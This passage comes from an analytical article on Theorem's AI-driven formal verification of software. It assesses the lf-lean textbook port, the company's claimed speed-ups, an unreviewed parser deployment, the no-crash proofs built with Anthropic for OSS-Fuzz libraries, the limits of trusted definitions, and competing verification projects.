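Independent evidence suggests that dependencies are a general problem. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a set of verification problems from Lean software projects, also showed that AI was less likely to find proofs that relied on long chains of dependencies. The models did better when given only the relevant parts of a project instead of all of it, but they still failed often.

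Even with the dependencies supplied, long statements were much harder. Theorem rated 93% of the shortest statements as easy for the models, based on how much computation they needed. That fell to 50% for statements with 14 to 16 new lines of code and to zero for those with 20 or more. Functions longer than 20 lines are common in ordinary software. Models have improved since February, so the cutoff has probably risen.

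### The 350-fold speed-up

Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole job: three months to translate the statements and 2.5 years to prove the translations correct. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 5,500 hours, about 370 times the 15 hours its staff spent on the six hard statements.

The 2.5-year figure comes from a survey of earlier projects such as seL4 and CompCert, in which teams verified a median of 2,558 lines of code per person-year. An appendix to the post applies this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof in the translation, which would give 84 years, not 2.5. The rate counts lines of verified code, not lines of proof. It gives 2.3 years for the 6,000 lines of Rocq source, close to the published figure, and almost ten years for the 25,000 lines of Lean.

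The rate also probably does not suit this task, because verifying an operating-system kernel involves working out why a complicated design is correct, whereas many proofs that a translation matches its source are repetitive. A human team would probably automate much of the work, as Gross and colleagues did with fiat-crypto.

A more serious problem is that the 15 hours exclude the work of building the system. Gross developed the specification generator and the grader, three people worked on the software that runs the AI agents, and three others extracted the Rocq problems from the textbook. Theorem doesn't report how long any of this took. If it took one person-year, the overall speed-up would be less than threefold.

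Theorem could reasonably reply that it can reuse the tools. In that case, the figure of 350 is a rough estimate of what the company might save on another project of the same kind and difficulty, not what it saved on this one.

The company also concludes that AI is getting better at verified software faster than expected. It bases this on a chart from METR, an organisation that measures AI progress by how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. The later project with Anthropic makes the conclusion plausible, but the chart is weak evidence for it. Theorem's trend line for verified software runs through four benchmarks, including lf-lean itself, and counts the time needed to write the code but not to prove it correct.

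### Where one specification is enough

lf-lean is only a port of a textbook, and Theorem's post concedes that textbook problems aren't real-world software engineering. Its defence is that the book progresses from simple definitions to closely connected proofs, which makes it a natural place to start measuring how AI copes with complexity. The models had probably seen the book in training, too, but Theorem points out that proving a translation correct is a different task from proving the original theorem.

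The textbook is also a favourable case because Rocq and Lean both give programs an exact mathematical meaning, and a tool for converting one into the other already existed. To verify a translation from COBOL to Java, people would first need to build precise models of both languages. They would have to do this only once for each pair of languages, so the basic argument still holds. In January 2026 Gross was considering Flocq, a Rocq library for floating-point arithmetic, as the next project, which would be a better test than a textbook.

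Theorem expects the approach to cover optimization, parallelization and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) as well as translation. In all of these, the existing code can serve as the specification, so a perfect translation preserves every bug in the original.

New features are harder because there is no old program to compare them with. Theorem argues that as software grows, many new features are transformations of existing ones, so their specifications follow easily. That is plausible for a faster search function that should return the same results as the old one, but much less so for a new rule about who may see a patient's medical records. Someone has to decide what the rule should be and check that the specification expresses it, and each new rule adds to this work. A constant amount of oversight is therefore realistic for maintaining and converting software,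 but Theorem hasn't shown that it extends to deciding what new software should do.

The specification generator is useful for training AI even if it never covers new features. It can turn any Rocq codebase into a set of automatically graded problems, and the proof assistant's error messages help a model improve its attempts. Theorem considers ordinary tests a poor substitute. It cites a study of about 100 large Java systems in which those with higher test coverage didn't have significantly fewer bugs.

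### A parser that nobody reviewed

VentureBeat reports that Theorem has customers in AI research, chip-design software and GPU computing, but names none of them. According to the company's Y Combinator profile, developers using verification have found previously unknown security flaws in GPU code and in cryptography, and have moved old systems to new code faster. The profile gives no details of these cases.

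VentureBeat describes a project for a customer that had a 1,500-page PDF specifying a data format, and an old parser (a program that reads such data) that crashed and leaked memory. The customer needed to raise the parser's speed from 10 megabits per second to 1 gigabit per second without adding new errors. Theorem's system wrote a few hundred lines of executable specification, meaning a simple program that defines the right output for any input. It also generated 16,000 lines of production code, which the customer deployed without anyone reviewing it by hand.

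Theorem compared the new parser with the specification using an "equivalence-checking harness", but VentureBeat doesn't specify what kind of checking this was. In chip design, equivalence checking often means proving that two circuits always give the same output. For software, a harness may simply run two programs on many inputs and look for differences, which is a form of property-based testing. If Theorem used this kind of testing, the parser may be very well tested, but it isn't formally verified.

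Under either reading, someone still has to make sure that a few hundred lines capture what matters in 1,500 pages. If the specification omits a rare type of message, a parser that also omits it will pass. Gross told VentureBeat that the customer can be confident that "no information is lost during parsing". As with lean-zip, however, that guarantee is not sufficient by itself. Comparing outputs also doesn't rule out memory leaks, which were among the original complaints.

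If the account is accurate, this is the best example so far of what Theorem is selling. The customer could rely on a short specification instead of 16,000 lines of code, and the new parser was a hundred times as fast as the old one. But the account comes from Theorem, and neither the customer nor an outside engineer has publicly confirmed it.

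## Proofs about compiled code, their limits and rival companies

Theorem's project with Anthropic, published in October 2026, gives outsiders more to examine than the parser did. The two companies used Claude to prove that parts of 123 open-source libraries don't crash on any input under 64 MB. The theorems cover 239 entry points, each of which feeds outside data into one part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and has invited others to verify them.

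### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see if any crash it. A typical fuzzer starts with a few sample files and changes them at random. When a changed file makes the program run code it hadn't run before, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. Nobody has to specify what the program should output, because the fuzzer detects only crashes and similar failures.

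Fuzzing finds many bugs, but like testing in general, it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

To fuzz a library, someone first writes a small function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the code under test. That function already contains most of a specification. If P is the compiled program, the theorem is

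for every input d smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally when run on d

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors (such as reading past the end of a buffer) and failures of assertions, the checks programmers put in their own code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the conversion from fuzz test to specification was automatic. Nobody had to write the 239 specifications by hand, much as nobody had to write the 1,276 for lf-lean. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

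A proof can cover so many inputs because its steps apply to all of them at once. Suppose a loop reads a file of n bytes, and i is the position of the next byte, counting from 0. The proof might show that i is less than n whenever the loop reads a byte. If the programmer wrote "continue while i ≤ n" instead of "i < n", the loop would read one byte too many, and the proof would fail at the case i = n. A failed proof can therefore show where a bug is, even if no test has triggered it.

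### Why the proofs are about machine code

Fiat-crypto's proofs stop at C code, so its users have to trust the compiler that turns C into processor instructions, and Keles points out that compilers have many bugs. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving theorems about the instructions themselves. This also means that one mathematical model of a processor covers programs written in C, C++ and Rust, which would otherwise each need their own model.

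Theorem's model of the processor and of a Linux process defines exactly what counts as a crash. It specifies how each processor instruction changes the registers and memory, and what happens when a program requests something from Linux, such as more memory. The model covers single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget and all their library code built into one file.

The processor is a RISC-V design, which is much less common than x86 or ARM but easier to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of strcmp, a standard function that compares two pieces of text. The version in musl, the small C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions on RISC-V. On Leip's x86 processor, glibc, the more common C library on Linux, uses a version with 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

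### Hundreds of bugs

OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both report that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles gives a figure of a billion lines, which may include abandoned attempts.

The proof for one entry point in cJSON, a library for the JSON data format, is 630,000 lines long and covers 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, whereas VentureBeat reported that eight is common. One reason for the higher ratio is that the proof follows individual instructions, including those from the C library. OpenNET gives a similar total of about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

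The work took a few weeks, compared with fifteen person-years for Fiat-crypto. But Fiat-crypto's proofs show that the code computes the right numbers, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic says that some went undetected for years. This is better evidence than Theorem's tests for the top-K bug, because nobody had told Claude where to look.

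If Claude had to fix a program before proving the theorem, the theorem applies only to the fixed version. Users benefit once the library's maintainers accept the fix and release it. The theorem also doesn't show that the fix is good, since a parser that rejects every file never crashes. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude couldn't prove, and parts of the trusted base that weren't already public.

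Theorem offers free verification to open-source projects. Anthropic also has a free service, OSS Scanner, that uses Claude to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's experience with scanning suggests why maintainers might want proofs too. In six months, its models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Proofs need not add to that backlog, because a machine can check them. A proof can also establish that code has no bugs of a certain kind, which a scanner can't do, so maintainers can stop looking for them.

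### What the proofs leave open

Few people run these libraries in the form Claude verified. As Anthropic acknowledges, most use x86 or ARM processors and load glibc separately when the program starts. A mistake in the C code will usually affect every processor, so the proofs are still good evidence about the versions people use. But libraries often contain code optimized for particular processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't cover that code.

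Because of the size limit, a program could satisfy the theorem and still crash on a 3 GB file, since a common type of counter overflows at 2^31, or about 2.1 billion. Users can avoid this by rejecting files over 64 MB. The theorems also cover only the 239 entry points, and users can't do much about functions that no fuzz test reaches.

The model also leaves out hardware faults and threads, which can corrupt memory if two of them change the same data at once. Machine-checked proofs can cover threads, though. Researchers recently took 102 days to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system that runs on several processor cores simultaneously.

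The largest gap is wrong behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. For example, a photo-sharing site may run smoothly while showing private albums to strangers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such bugs as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work. The company tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Searching for bugs this way can't show that none are left.

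A proof could show that, but only if someone wrote down the implicit rules. Claude proved one theorem of this kind, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard, but most software has no such standard.

### Who checks the definitions?

Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, argues that a bug report is easier to trust than a claim that software is verified. Anyone can run the program on the reported input and see it fail. A proof has to hold for every input, and a mistake anywhere in the trusted base can undermine the whole proof.

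People used to rely partly on the researchers' reputation when deciding whether to trust "formally verified" software. Experts reviewed projects such as CompCert and seL4 at length and built other systems on them, and they still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those experts can review. Keles would like people to drop the phrase and say which properties they have proved, about which program and under what assumptions. The project with Anthropic does this fairly well.

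Tolmach and Klaus give examples of what goes wrong when AI writes the definitions. One comes from FaithformBench, a test of how accurately AI translates mathematics into formal statements. The researchers gave an AI the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption can never hold and the false claim becomes provable.

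Similar mistakes occur with software. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database etcd keeps its servers in agreement, it produced something close to the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. The formal model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same benchmark, specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real program.

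The no-crash proofs largely avoid this problem because their specifications came mechanically from existing tests. An AI that writes a specification for new software has no such test to start from, so the criticism applies less to Theorem's work with Anthropic than to its broader hope of using specifications to oversee AI-written software.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells "high-assurance" cryptography. The verification of these libraries did not cover everything users might expect. Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account and closing its proposed fixes. This is one side of the dispute, and Cryspen has published its own response on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Such disputes still support Keles's request for more precise claims.

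One reply to these worries is that the trusted base can be much smaller than the proof. Leip argues that the processor model and the checker require work only once, and that the statements about each program are short. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal that rest on about 26,000 trusted lines, which reduces the amount to review by a factor of about 250.

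But 26,000 lines is still about three times the length of seL4's C code. Keles thinks working with machine code solves only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux remain large and can be wrong. The team that verified xv6 found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model it was using.

Another reply is to test the definitions. Tolmach and Klaus suggest turning the model into a program, then running it and the original on the same generated inputs to look for differences. Claude's work for Anthropic included a similar test. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. To check that description against Python's actual behavior, the researchers compared the interpreter with standard Python on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the other 850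 or so programs involved known edge cases.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy the functions of standard Python into Lean. The agents tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. They have finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total. The work has produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory.

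These tests can miss rare cases, but they are worthwhile because many proofs can share one processor model and every user of the model has a reason to test it.

A new program's specification can't be compared with anything, but writing it can expose mistakes in the plan. According to Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company's engineers tried to prove that a proposed rule for the Monad blockchain would always leave users able to pay their fees. They started before anyone wrote the code and found a flaw in the rule within a few weeks. They later proved that the real C++ function matches their model.

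### Rivals

Several groups are using AI to prove properties of real software, and they differ mainly in what they prove and what people must trust.

| Project | What it proves | What people must trust besides the proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries don't crash on inputs under 64 MB | Specifications from fuzz tests; models of RISC-V and a Linux process |
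| Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code | Signal's code has several security properties | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |
| Zellic and V12 | A small x86 program behaves as specified once its main code starts | Models of x86 and Linux; assumptions about the processor and system |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Properties of C programs and hardware designs | Specifications and the translation of code into Lean |
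| Verified Garbage | Cryptographic code gives correct results in constant time | Specifications and models of six instruction sets |

DeepMind's project proves deeper properties than Theorem's but covers only one library. Its theorems include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a theft. A proof that the code won't crash wouldn't catch a flaw in either property. Chaudhuri and colleagues also worked with unmodified code for the type of ARM processor found in most phones. An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and the system accepted only proofs of the approved specifications.

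Zellic, a security company, is working on the x86 programs that Theorem's model leaves out. Its first result is narrow because the theorem assumes a specific processor and allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. But Zellic began the project in mid-September 2026 and published a proof by the end of October, which suggests that rivals can catch up quickly.

Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that AI wrote entirely in assembly, the human-readable form of machine code. Its proofs cover timing as well as correctness, so they address the assumption that fiat-crypto leaves to the compiler and processor, as far as the processor models are accurate. Established verification firms are using similar methods on existing code. Runtime Verification, where Tolmach and Klaus work, describes in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* proving a first theorem about the Linux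 kernel's 90,000 lines of Rust without changing the code.

Theorem, whose seed round was $6 million, has much less money than some of its competitors. Axiom, which started with AI for mathematics, raised $200 million in March 2026, and &Truth has raised $70 million.

Harmonic also began with mathematics and has since moved into software. Theorem has focused on programs from the start and aims to build AI that is as good at verifying programs as at writing Python. Its founders' interest in oversight also gives them a reason to care about how much a person must review, not only how many theorems an AI can prove.

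That focus may matter more than Theorem's ability to train models. Claude, a general-purpose model that anyone can pay to use, wrote the proofs in the project with Anthropic. Andrews and Zhang used another version of Claude for Python. If general models keep improving at writing proofs, Theorem's advantage will have to come from what they can't yet reliably supply, such as accurate machine models and specifications that people can check.
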